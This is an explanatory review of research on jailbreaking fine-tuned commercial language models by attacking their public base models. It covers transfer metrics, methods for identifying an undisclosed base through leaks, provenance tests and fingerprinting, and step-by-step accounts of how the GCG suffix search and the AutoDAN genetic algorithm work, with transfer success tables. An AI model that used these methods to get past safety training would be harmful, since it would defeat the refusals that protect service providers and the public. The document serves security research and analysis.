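# Jailbreak attacks that exploit knowledge of a model's pretrained base

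## Attack settings, public base models and how transfer is counted

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Research on jailbreaks usually treats the target model as a single object that the attacker either can or cannot inspect. Many commercial models fall between these two cases because a company has downloaded a model released by another company, trained it further on its own data and sold access to the result. Outsiders cannot inspect the company's version, but they can download the original model and search it for weaknesses without limit. How much this helps them depends on how much of the original model's behaviour remains after the extra training.

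A chat model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or refuse them. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are written examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse, using examples and comparisons in which the request is harmful and the preferred answer declines it.

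A model learns to refuse late in training, on top of abilities it already has, and an unusual enough prompt can get around the refusal. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or role-play. Others use an automated search, such as GCG, to find a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that makes the model comply when appended to the request.

### One base, thousands of fine-tunes

Most companies cannot afford to train a capable model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one is cheap. In *One Leak Away*, the main study of jailbreaks that pass from a downloadable model to its descendants, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for a new task in about 45 minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Anyone with a specialised use in mind therefore has good reason to start from somebody else's model.

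Most of this sharing happens on the website Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025 and that users were increasingly publishing their own fine-tunes and other derivatives. The site also records which model each derivative came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million of these models, uses the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 as an example, with one original and 146 derivatives. Popular models have far larger families. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 2,625 fine-tunes (model tree on the page for githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*). Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 2,831 (model tree on the page for basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*).

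Counts for whole model families are even higher, but they use a looser definition. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that found 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day through the first seven months of the year. "Derivative" includes compressed copies and repackaged builds, so the number of models that were trained further must be smaller. None of these counts includes companies' private fine-tunes, which an attacker cannot simply download.

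### What "pretrained" means in this literature

The word "pretrained" can mislead here. Model developers mostly use it in the narrow sense given above. For instance, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* page lists Meta's "pretrained" and "instruction tuned" models separately. Tan and colleagues use the word for whatever model came before the fine-tune. Their "pretrained" models are finished chat models such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-7b-it, all of which had been through SFT and some form of reinforcement learning, according to their appendix. The Hugging Face tree for Qwen illustrates both usages. Its "base model" is the raw Qwen2.5-7B, the Instruct version is a fine-tune of that, and the 2,625 models below are fine-tunes of the Instruct version.

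Here, "public base" means the downloadable checkpoint that someone fine-tuned, whatever training it had already received. In the main experiments, the public base is a chat model with safety training.

Whether the public base is a chat model or a raw pretrained model affects how far the results generalize. A chat model and its fine-tune learned to refuse from the same safety training, so a prompt that defeats the refusals of one has a fair chance against the other. A raw model has few refusals to defeat. If a company starts from raw weights and does its own safety training, an attacker who downloads those weights has no model closely resembling the target on which to test the attack. Success against fine-tuned chat models is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work in that case.

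### What the attacker can reach

Researchers sort attacks by the access they require. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, so they can run the model on their own machines, read its hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token at each layer) and calculate gradients, which indicate how a change in the prompt would shift the probability of a given answer. The GCG attack needs white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. With no-box access, the attacker has no contact with the model until they deliver the finished prompt, so they cannot test and revise drafts on it.

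Labels such as white-box and black-box describe access to one model, but an attack on a fine-tune involves two. In the attacks covered here, the attacker has white-box access to the public base and black-box or no-box access to the fine-tune. The attacker also has to know which base the company used, either because the company has announced it or because the service's answers reveal it.

The first and latest versions of *One Leak Away* differ on the attacker's access to the fine-tune. In the first, which Tan, Yu and Sakuma posted in December 2025, the attacker could query it. In the latest, from October 2026 and with Rui Wen as an additional author, the attacker has no access to it. This changes how the attack can work. In the pseudocode of an earlier version, the search for a prompt stops once the prompt works on both the base and the fine-tune, which requires querying the fine-tune. Under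 the later assumption, the attacker has to choose a prompt using only the base, or the base and some stand-in fine-tunes that they made or downloaded.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the attacker. Companies that sell a model usually sell query access to it, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that black-box access is common in practice. But queries cost money and leave records, and a provider may notice a customer who sends hundreds of strange prompts. An attacker with query access can do at least as well as the no-box results, because they can run the same attack and ignore the target's replies.

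### Three rates and a worked example

A transfer attack is one that the attacker prepares on one model, the source, and uses on another, the target. Here the source is usually the public base and the target a fine-tune. To score such an attack, researchers collect a set of N prompts, give them to a model and have a judge (usually another language model) decide which answers count as successful jailbreaks. Write J(M, x) = 1 if prompt x succeeds on model M, and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that succeed on one model:

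ASR(M) = (1/N) × Σ J(M, xᵢ)

The transfer success rate is the share that succeed on both the source S and the target T:

TSR(S→T) = (1/N) × Σ J(S, xᵢ) × J(T, xᵢ)

Dividing the second by the first gives the conditional transfer rate, the share of the prompts that worked on the source which also work on the target:

Conditional transfer rate(S→T) = TSR(S→T) / ASR(S)

Tan and colleagues report an ASR of 45% for GCG on Llama-2-7b-chat and an average TSR of 24.4% on five fine-tunes of that model. Out of 100 prompts, 45 worked on the base, and on average about 24 of those also worked on a fine-tune. The conditional transfer rate is therefore 24.4 / 45, or about 54%.

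The 54% is rough because the two figures come from separate tables and may not describe the same batch of prompts. In an earlier version of the paper, the ASR of GCG on the same base was 35% while the TSR was already 24.4%, which would make the conditional rate 70%. With 100 prompts, an ASR of 45% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. These numbers probably don't support an estimate more precise than "between half and three quarters".

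TSR and the conditional rate can also rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack works on 90 of 100 prompts against the base and 45 of those carry over, while another works on only 20 but 18 of them carry over. The first has a higher TSR (45% against 18%) but a much lower conditional rate (50% against 90%). An attacker who wants results will choose the first. Someone asking whether a method finds weaknesses that fine-tuning doesn't remove learns more from the second, because a high TSR may only mean that the attack was very strong on the base.

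A prompt counts towards the TSR only if it succeeds on the source, so the TSR can never exceed the ASR on the source. This requirement makes little difference for GCG on the Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tunes. The earlier version reports a plain ASR of 25.6% on the fine-tunes and a TSR of 24.4%, so hardly any prompts worked on a fine-tune after failing on the base. The same tables also include attacks that don't use the base. One of these is PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. Its listed TSR is 67% on the fine-tunes of DeepSeek's chat model, but its ASR on the chat model is 47%, which is impossible under the definition if the prompts are the same. The 67% is almost certainly the plain ASR on the fine-tunes, which is the sensible measure for an attack that doesn't use the base.

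### The shared test bed

Several experiments on this subject use the same collection of models, which Tan and colleagues built from eight public bases for *One Leak Away*.

| Public base | Developer | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Meta | July 2023 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Meta | July 2023 |
| Qwen-7b-chat | Alibaba | September 2023 |
| Baichuan2-7b-Chat | Baichuan | September 2023 |
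| Deepseek-7b-chat | DeepSeek | January 2024 |
| Gemma-7b-it | Google | March 2024 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | Meta | July 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct | Alibaba | December 2024 |

The researchers fine-tuned each base separately on five public datasets, for a total of forty fine-tunes. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol contain programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The datasets range from about 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Each fine-tune ran for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, of 1e-5.

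This training is fairly light, and a lightly trained fine-tune might keep more of its base's weaknesses than one that a company has worked on for weeks. Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of epochs for one base and one dataset (Llama-2-7b-chat and Alpaca), and the TSR of their own purpose-built attack stayed roughly level. This is some evidence that training intensity has little effect on transfer, but it covers only one pairing out of forty and one attack.

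The main attack prompts start from 100 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions released with GCG in 2023. The researchers repeated the main comparison with two other lists, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct. They used Llama-2-13b-chat, which is also one of the eight bases, to judge the answers by rules from the HarmBench project. To count, an answer must be an unambiguous and substantial instance of the harmful behaviour. Vague or very short answers do not count, and neither does a discussion of the behaviour. If the request calls for a program, the answer must contain actual code.

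An automatic judge can pass an answer that sounds compliant but contains nothing useful. To check for this, two annotators read 50 answers that the judge had passed, all from the paper's own attack on the Alpaca fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-chat. They found specific harmful content in 37. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague, incomplete or buried in role-play, and none was gibberish. Requiring specific harmful content would therefore have removed about a quarter of the successes in this sample. The check does not show how many real successes the judge missed, because nobody read the answers it had failed. It also covers only one attack on one fine-tune, and other attacks produce different kinds of answers.

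The tested models are small, at 7 to 13 billion parameters, and old. At the end of 2026, the newest is about two years old and the two Llama 2 models are more than three. The *Llama 3.1-8B* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks that model 197th of the 237 it follows, and Llama 3.1 is slightly newer than the Llama 3 tested here. The tested models are still relevant because people continue to fine-tune old models and use the results. For example, the 2,625 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct descend from a model in the table. But developers have changed their safety training since 2023, so a success rate against Llama 2 is a poor guide to the rate against a base model released this year.

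### When harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023, and papers on it have appeared steadily since. The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on them degraded safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's safety became weaker when the new data were more similar to the original safety training data. Low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%.

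In extreme cases, fine-tuning on harmless data alone can remove nearly all of a model's safety training. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2026) reports a complete loss in one of OpenAI's GPT models, to which the researchers had only black-box access. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that the jailbreak success rate in models that take audio rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The fine-tuned models could still detect that a request was harmful, but they had lost the tendency to refuse it. The 87.12% figure is the worst case, from data the researchers had filtered for closeness to harmful content, and an ordinary company's dataset would normally raise the rate less.

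This is a serious confound when measuring transfer. If fine-tuning has already broken a model's refusals, almost any prompt will work on it, including one the attacker prepared on the base model. The attack's success would then look like the result of an inherited weakness, even though the base contributed nothing.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the light fine-tuning in their test bed had removed refusal by giving every model the AdvBench requests with no attack added. The success rate was near zero for both the bases and the fine-tunes, and exactly zero for the Llama 2 models, so the fine-tuning had not removed it. But a fine-tuned model may refuse every plain request and still be easier to jailbreak, in which case part of the measured transfer would come from a general weakening.

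In the same paper, the researchers also ran GCG directly on each fine-tune with white-box access. If fine-tuning had made the models generally easier to break, this attack should have succeeded more often on the fine-tunes than on the bases. On the HarmBench requests, however, the average success rate on the fine-tunes was within two percentage points of the rate on the base for all eight bases, sometimes above it and sometimes below. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the rate was 48.8% on the fine-tunes and 47% on the base. At least against GCG, these fine-tunes were about as hard to jailbreak as their bases, so general weakening is unlikely to explain much of the transfer recorded in the test bed.

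## Finding out which public base a service was built on

In the experiments on the shared test bed, the attacker knows which base the target came from because the researchers made the target. An attacker targeting a commercial service has to learn this from the company, a leak or the service's answers.

### Announcements and leaks

Some companies announce which public model they built on. Tan and colleagues cite Replit and Phind, which make AI tools for programmers and have both said publicly that they fine-tuned well-known open models. A respected base lends credibility to a company that could not have trained such a model itself. Tan and colleagues call such announcements widespread, but they don't count the companies that make them, and two examples from one industry are weak evidence.

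A company that doesn't name its base model may not keep it secret for long. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor said in its marketing that it had continued pretraining a base model and then applied reinforcement learning, but it didn't name the base. According to AI Engineering's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, a developer debugging Cursor's API (the interface through which programs query a model) came across an internal identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's.

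Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Kimi K2.5 licence may have made it harder for Cursor to stay silent. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a post on a personal website, quotes a clause that requires certain commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, but Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". Such a clause helps attackers because any company that complies with it publicly discloses its base.

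The discovery remained useful for the next version, Composer 2.5, which also starts from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that two committees of the US House of Representatives spent months investigating how Chinese open-weight models spread through American companies. By November 2026 Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, had told the committees that it would explore phasing out these models. Such investigations reveal which bases companies use, but they also give other companies a reason to hide theirs.

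In the Composer case, the identifier was a stronger clue than the matching tokenizer. It named the exact model, whereas developers often use the same tokenizer for several models in a family.

Knowing the base may also have helped an attacker less here than in the test bed. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5. Training on that scale may remove weaknesses that the test bed's light fine-tuning leaves in place.

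### A provenance test, step by step

If nobody has revealed the base, an attacker can try to infer it from the service's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a statistical test that needs only queries. The test is intended for licence enforcement, when a developer suspects that a startup has fine-tuned the developer's model and is selling the result as original work, but an attacker can use it too.

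The test relies on fine-tuning leaving many of a model's habits alone. Given a fragment of text that could continue in many ways, a fine-tune will pick the same next token as its parent more often than an unrelated model will. The tester samples T short random fragments and avoids ones like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. Each fragment goes to the suspect model g and to the candidate parent f, and the tester records only the first token of each reply. The similarity of the two models is the share of fragments on which those tokens match:

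μ(f, g) = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The bracketed term is 1 when the tokens match on fragment xⱼ and 0 when they don't.

No fixed value of μ proves that the suspect descends from the candidate, because unrelated models agree some of the time and heavier fine-tuning lowers μ for a true parent. The tester therefore also measures the suspect's similarity to a set of control models, which should resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but not be ancestors of the suspect. The tester accepts the candidate as the base only if it is more similar to the suspect than every control is, by more than chance would explain.

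For each control, a z-test (a standard test for comparing two proportions) gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the candidate were no closer than the control. Running many tests makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the tester applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter thresholds. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

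Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 45% of fragments and with the closest control on 38%. With 100 fragments, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the candidate fails this comparison. With 3,000 fragments, the probability is below one in ten million, so the candidate passes.

An attacker will usually have a list of possible bases. With such a list, the tester measures the suspect model's similarity to every candidate and control, then checks whether the highest similarity is significantly greater than all the others. If the highest similarity is to a control, the test returns no parent.

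Nikolić and colleagues tried this version on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in two groups. One group had 10 pretrained models and 100 derivatives, with one to four billion parameters each. The other had 57 pretrained models and 383 derivatives, each with fewer than one billion. They report precision (the share of the test's parent identifications that are correct) and recall (the share of true parent-child pairs that the test finds).

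| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion | Recall, 1–4 billion | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones, and precision was 90% to 95%. Using more prompts improves recall but lowers precision somewhat, because a larger sample also detects slight similarities between unrelated models. Recall also has a limit, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in one group and 89% in the other, and more prompts would not help in the remaining cases.

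The queries are cheap because each needs only one token in reply. An attacker can send fewer by generating 64 random fragments for each one they use and keeping the one on which the known models disagree most. This cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with about the same accuracy, although the formal guarantee against false positives no longer holds. All the extra work happens on models the attacker can run privately. The fragments are also harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests should not block them.

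Commercial services are harder targets than these benchmarks. The largest model tested had four billion parameters. The researchers also assumed that a model always returns its most likely token. Many services instead choose at random among likely tokens, so the tester has to repeat each query to find the most likely one. A service may also place hidden instructions before the user's text, which could change the first word of the reply. The choice of controls also affects precision, which fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones when the researchers used only four controls, picked at random.

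### Where the "over 90%" figure comes from

Tan and colleagues write that an attacker can often identify an undisclosed base "with over 90% detection accuracy using only black-box queries". They cite three papers, but only the one by Nikolić and colleagues addresses this question, and it supports a weaker claim. Its test is correct at least 90% of the time when it identifies a parent model, but it misses between 10% and 20% of the fine-tuned models.

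Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether a service that advertises a particular model is running exactly that model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy and collects several answers from each. A simple measure of agreement counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The auditor then computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

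MMD = agreement within the copy's answers + agreement within the service's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets agree as often as answers from the same set, and the distance between the sets is near zero. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to mark text as machine-written. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released, so even a service that names its model may be running something slightly different.

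This test is meant to detect fine-tuning, among other changes. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 1e-6, and the test detected the change more than half the time after one epoch. The fine-tunes in the shared test bed used at least eight times as many examples and ten times the learning rate. If an attacker compared one of them with its base, the test would probably return "different", as it would for two unrelated models.

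The size of the distance is more informative. Across 13 chat models, Gao and colleagues found that members of a family, such as the Llama models, were usually closer to each other than to models of similar size from other families. An attacker could use this to narrow down the family, but they did not measure how often the model nearest to a fine-tune is the one it was fine-tuned from.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models were trained independently, which require the weights of both. Before training, a developer fills a network with random numbers, and the order of its hidden units (the individual components of a layer) has no meaning. If two models started from different random numbers, pairing each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other gives a random order. If one model descends from the other, each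 unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a pairing at least this orderly.

Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descended from Llama 2-70B. But the tests require the target's weights, and an attacker who had those could attack the target directly and wouldn't need the base.

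The claim also applies under only one of the two access assumptions in *One Leak Away*, because a no-box attacker cannot run a query-based test. That attacker needs an announcement, a leak or somebody else's findings to identify the base.

### Fingerprinting with fewer queries

Much of the newer work is called fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a signature that distinguishes one model from others and usually comes from the model's own characteristics.

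Some methods use very few queries. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains that LLMmap sends eight fixed probes to an application and passes the answers to a trained classifier, which identifies the model and its version. The classifier can only choose from versions in its training data, so for a private fine-tune it can at best identify a closely related model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined LLMmap with model equality testing to audit unofficial "shadow" APIs that claim to offer well-known models. At one provider, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically distinct from those of the official versions.

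Another approach is to replace a few words in a prompt and measure how much the reply changes, on the theory that a fine-tuned model and its base react alike. *Stemma* (2026) used one such method, ZeroPrint, with two prompts and four altered versions of each, sending every one 20 times, for a total of about 200 queries. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) refines this by subtracting each model's average change before comparing the two models change by change. On LeaFBench, a fingerprinting benchmark, it consistently beat earlier methods that need no training.

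A few fingerprinting methods resemble jailbreaks. TRAP, also described in *Say Shibboleth*, searches for an adversarial suffix that makes a particular model likely to return a chosen answer, then checks whether the suspect application returns it too. If a suffix found on the base also worked on the service, it would identify the base and give an attacker early evidence that optimized strings carry over from the base to the service.

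Other methods need information that outsiders rarely have. Some rely on the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, and *FLIPS* (2026) notes that these methods can't be used when the service hides those values. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests, but they require the base's training data, which even the developers of open-weight models may not want to disclose.

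### Heavy training, merging and distillation

All query-based tests depend on the fine-tuned model still behaving like its base. Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive training on large and varied data, changes to the architecture, or deliberate disguise can erase the resemblance. They tested ordinary derivatives whose makers were not trying to evade detection, so the accuracy figures don't cover a provider who wants to hide the base and could, for example, add noise to the service's outputs.

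Traces of the base model can remain in the weights after extensive further training. Zhu and colleagues still detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. But access to the weights isn't always enough to identify the base. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that existing approaches can fail to distinguish models in many comparisons of lineage. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight-based fingerprints designed for text models performed poorly on models that also handle other kinds of input.

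A model merged from parts of several others has more than one parent, so a query test that returns only the most similar model would miss the other parents. Zhu and colleagues can compare models piece by piece, and they found that StripedHyena-7B shares layers with Mistral-7B.

Researchers disagree about whether distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another (the teacher), counts as descent. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* treats distillation as a form of derivation to detect, while Zhu and colleagues class a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights. An attacker who runs a query test on a distilled model may well identify the teacher, whose style the model has copied, even though the model's weights came from elsewhere.

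### Choosing the wrong relative

Models from the same family are the easiest to confuse. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, their test detected every swap except some between two Llama models. It distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B in 76% of trials, and the 8B version of Llama 3.1 from the 70B version in 75%.

How much a wrong identification weakens an attack probably depends on what the two models share. Two sizes from one family can be closely related. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, for example, and Zhu and colleagues traced the smaller model's layers to specific layers of the larger one. Confusing a chat model with the raw pretrained model behind it could be worse, because success on the raw model is little evidence that an attack will get past the target's refusals. A base from another developer can still be useful. The purpose-built attack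 by Tan and colleagues often had a TSR above 60% from a mismatched base, though it usually did better from the right one.

An attacker who cannot decide between two or three bases can prepare prompts on each and send them all. This mostly takes extra computing time, though it also means sending the service a few more suspicious messages. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) would suit this plan because it produces a shortlist. It repeatedly tests whether any remaining candidate is unusually similar to the target, adds that model to the shortlist, and stops when none stands out. The tester chooses in advance the probability that the shortlist includes every true relative among the candidates.

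## GCG and AutoDAN: run on the base, then tried on its fine-tunes

An attacker who has identified the public base model behind a service can run an existing white-box attack on that base and send the resulting prompts to the service. Tan and colleagues tested this on the shared test bed with two well-known attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. They also ran both attacks directly on the fine-tunes, which measures how much an attacker loses by having only the base.

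### How GCG searches for a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens. The algorithm changes the suffix one token at a time, searching for a version that makes the model comply.

The algorithm compares suffixes by how close each one brings the model to complying. Zou and colleagues measure this as the probability that the answer will open with an affirmative phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to ...". A model that starts this way will usually go on to answer the request. Targeting a complete harmful answer would work less well, because a request has many possible answers and the attacker would have to choose one in advance. Targeting only "Sure" is also risky, because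 a suffix could make that word likely just by changing the subject.

Write x for the request with its suffix and t₁ to t_H for the tokens of the affirmative opening. The loss is:

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the loss uses the probability of one token of the opening, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A lower loss means the opening is more likely. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of 0.045 and the loss is 3.1.

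Finding a suffix with a low loss is difficult because tokens are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can change each pixel by a tiny amount, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single swaps, far too many to test at every step. GCG uses gradients to narrow them down:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss if it were swapped in.
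2. Shortlist the tokens with the best estimates at each position.
3. Choose a few hundred single swaps at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each of them and calculate the actual loss.
5. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, then start again from step 1.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient is a linear approximation, and replacing a whole token is a large enough change to make it inaccurate. Considering every position also helps. An older method, AutoPrompt, tests replacements at only one position per step. On Llama-2-7b-chat, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% of harmful requests and GCG on 56%.

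The same procedure can produce a universal suffix, which works on many requests. The algorithm adds up the losses for several requests and looks for swaps that lower the total. Zou and colleagues tuned one suffix on 25 requests this way, and it succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7b-chat. The ensemble version of the attack adds up the losses of several models to try to find a suffix that works on other models too.

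### How AutoDAN evolves readable prompts

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish. A service can detect them by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to generate prompts that read like ordinary writing and so pass this check. The name refers to "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a series of handwritten jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character with no restrictions.

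AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines the best candidates in a population. It starts with a handwritten jailbreak, and a language model rewrites this into many variants that form the first population. The algorithm scores each prompt with the same loss as GCG. It carries the best prompts into the next round unchanged and draws parents for the remaining places at random, with a prompt about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one whose loss is higher by one.

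Pairs of parent prompts exchange sentences, and a language model rewords some of the results. The algorithm also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then substitutes high-scoring words for their near-synonyms in other prompts. Liu and colleagues found that the loss stopped falling in a version without this word-level step, while the full version kept improving. The search ends when the model's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or after a maximum number of rounds.

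Neither attack can run directly on a fine-tune behind an ordinary API. GCG needs gradients, which require access to the model's weights. AutoDAN needs only the loss, which is calculated from the probability of a particular opening to the model's response. A well-trained model would almost never produce that opening, and a service that returns only text does not reveal its probability. The attacker can instead run either attack on the public base and hope that the resulting prompts also work on the fine-tune.

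### Does it have to be the right base?

To test whether the choice of base matters, Tan and colleagues ran GCG on seven public bases and tried each base's prompts on the fine-tunes of all seven. They averaged the results over each base's five fine-tunes. Prompts from a fine-tune's own base had a substantially higher transfer success rate than prompts from other bases.

TSR cannot exceed the success rate on the source, so the comparison favours bases that are easy to jailbreak. On AdvBench, the limit is 24% for GCG prompts from Llama-2-13b-chat and 72% for those from Baichuan2. Llama-2-13b-chat is still the best source for attacking its own fine-tunes, and this bias cannot explain that result because the model is resistant to jailbreaks.

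A fine-tune also shares its base's tokenizer and usually its developer's approach to safety training, so the benefit might not come from the weights. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) partly tests this by tuning GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7b-chat and trying them on Llama-2-13b-chat, then doing the reverse. The two models have the same developer and tokenizer, but the suffixes failed to transfer in either direction. The test from the smaller model to the larger one is more informative, because the suffixes tuned on the 13-billion-parameter model were weak even on that model, raising its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

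### Base access compared with full access

On the AdvBench requests, GCG prompts from Llama-2-7b-chat had a TSR of 24.4% on its fine-tunes, compared with 47.4% when Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on the fine-tunes with full access. For Baichuan2, the figures were 39.6% and 70.2%. With AutoDAN, they were 6.2% and 15.8% for the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, and 78.6% and 100% for the DeepSeek fine-tunes.

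The table below gives the results for all eight bases on the HarmBench requests. Each figure is an average over five fine-tunes, and the ratio is the result from the base divided by the result with full access.

| Public base | GCG, from base | GCG, full access | Ratio | AutoDAN, from base | AutoDAN, full access | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.0% | 48.8% | 0.51 | 11.0% | 18.2% | 0.60 |
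| Llama-2-13b-chat | 11.6% | 27.2% | 0.43 | 10.4% | 21.4% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 24.2% | 70.0% | 0.35 | 20.2% | 48.2% | 0.42 |
| Deepseek-7b-chat | 25.2% | 64.6% | 0.39 | 77.6% | 99.4% | 0.78 |
| Qwen-7b-chat | 17.0% | 57.0% | 0.30 | 58.2% | 90.0% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct | 31.0% | 62.0% | 0.50 | 59.8% | 89.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 16.2% | 41.8% | 0.39 | 24.4% | 46.0% | 0.53 |
| Baichuan2-7b-Chat | 40.8% | 68.6% | 0.59 | 51.2% | 88.0% | 0.58 |

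With GCG, an attacker who has only the base gets between 30% and 59% of the success rate possible with full access. With AutoDAN, the range is 42% to 78%. Results on the third list of requests, MaliciousInstruct, are similar except for AutoDAN on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, where the success rate was 20.2% with only the base and 22.2% with full access.

If each run used 100 requests, as on AdvBench, each ratio could easily be off by 0.1 or more, so the difference between Gemma and Llama-2-13b, for instance, is too small to interpret. The general pattern is more reliable because it appears for every base and on all three lists. It also doesn't seem to depend much on the fine-tuning data. On AdvBench, GCG's TSR on the five Llama-2-7b fine-tunes ranged only from 21% on the Dolly version to 27% on the CodeAlpaca version.

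For GCG, the ratio is nearly the same as the conditional transfer rate, because GCG with full access succeeds about as often on the fine-tunes as on the base. However, the particular strings that worked on the base often fail on the fine-tunes.

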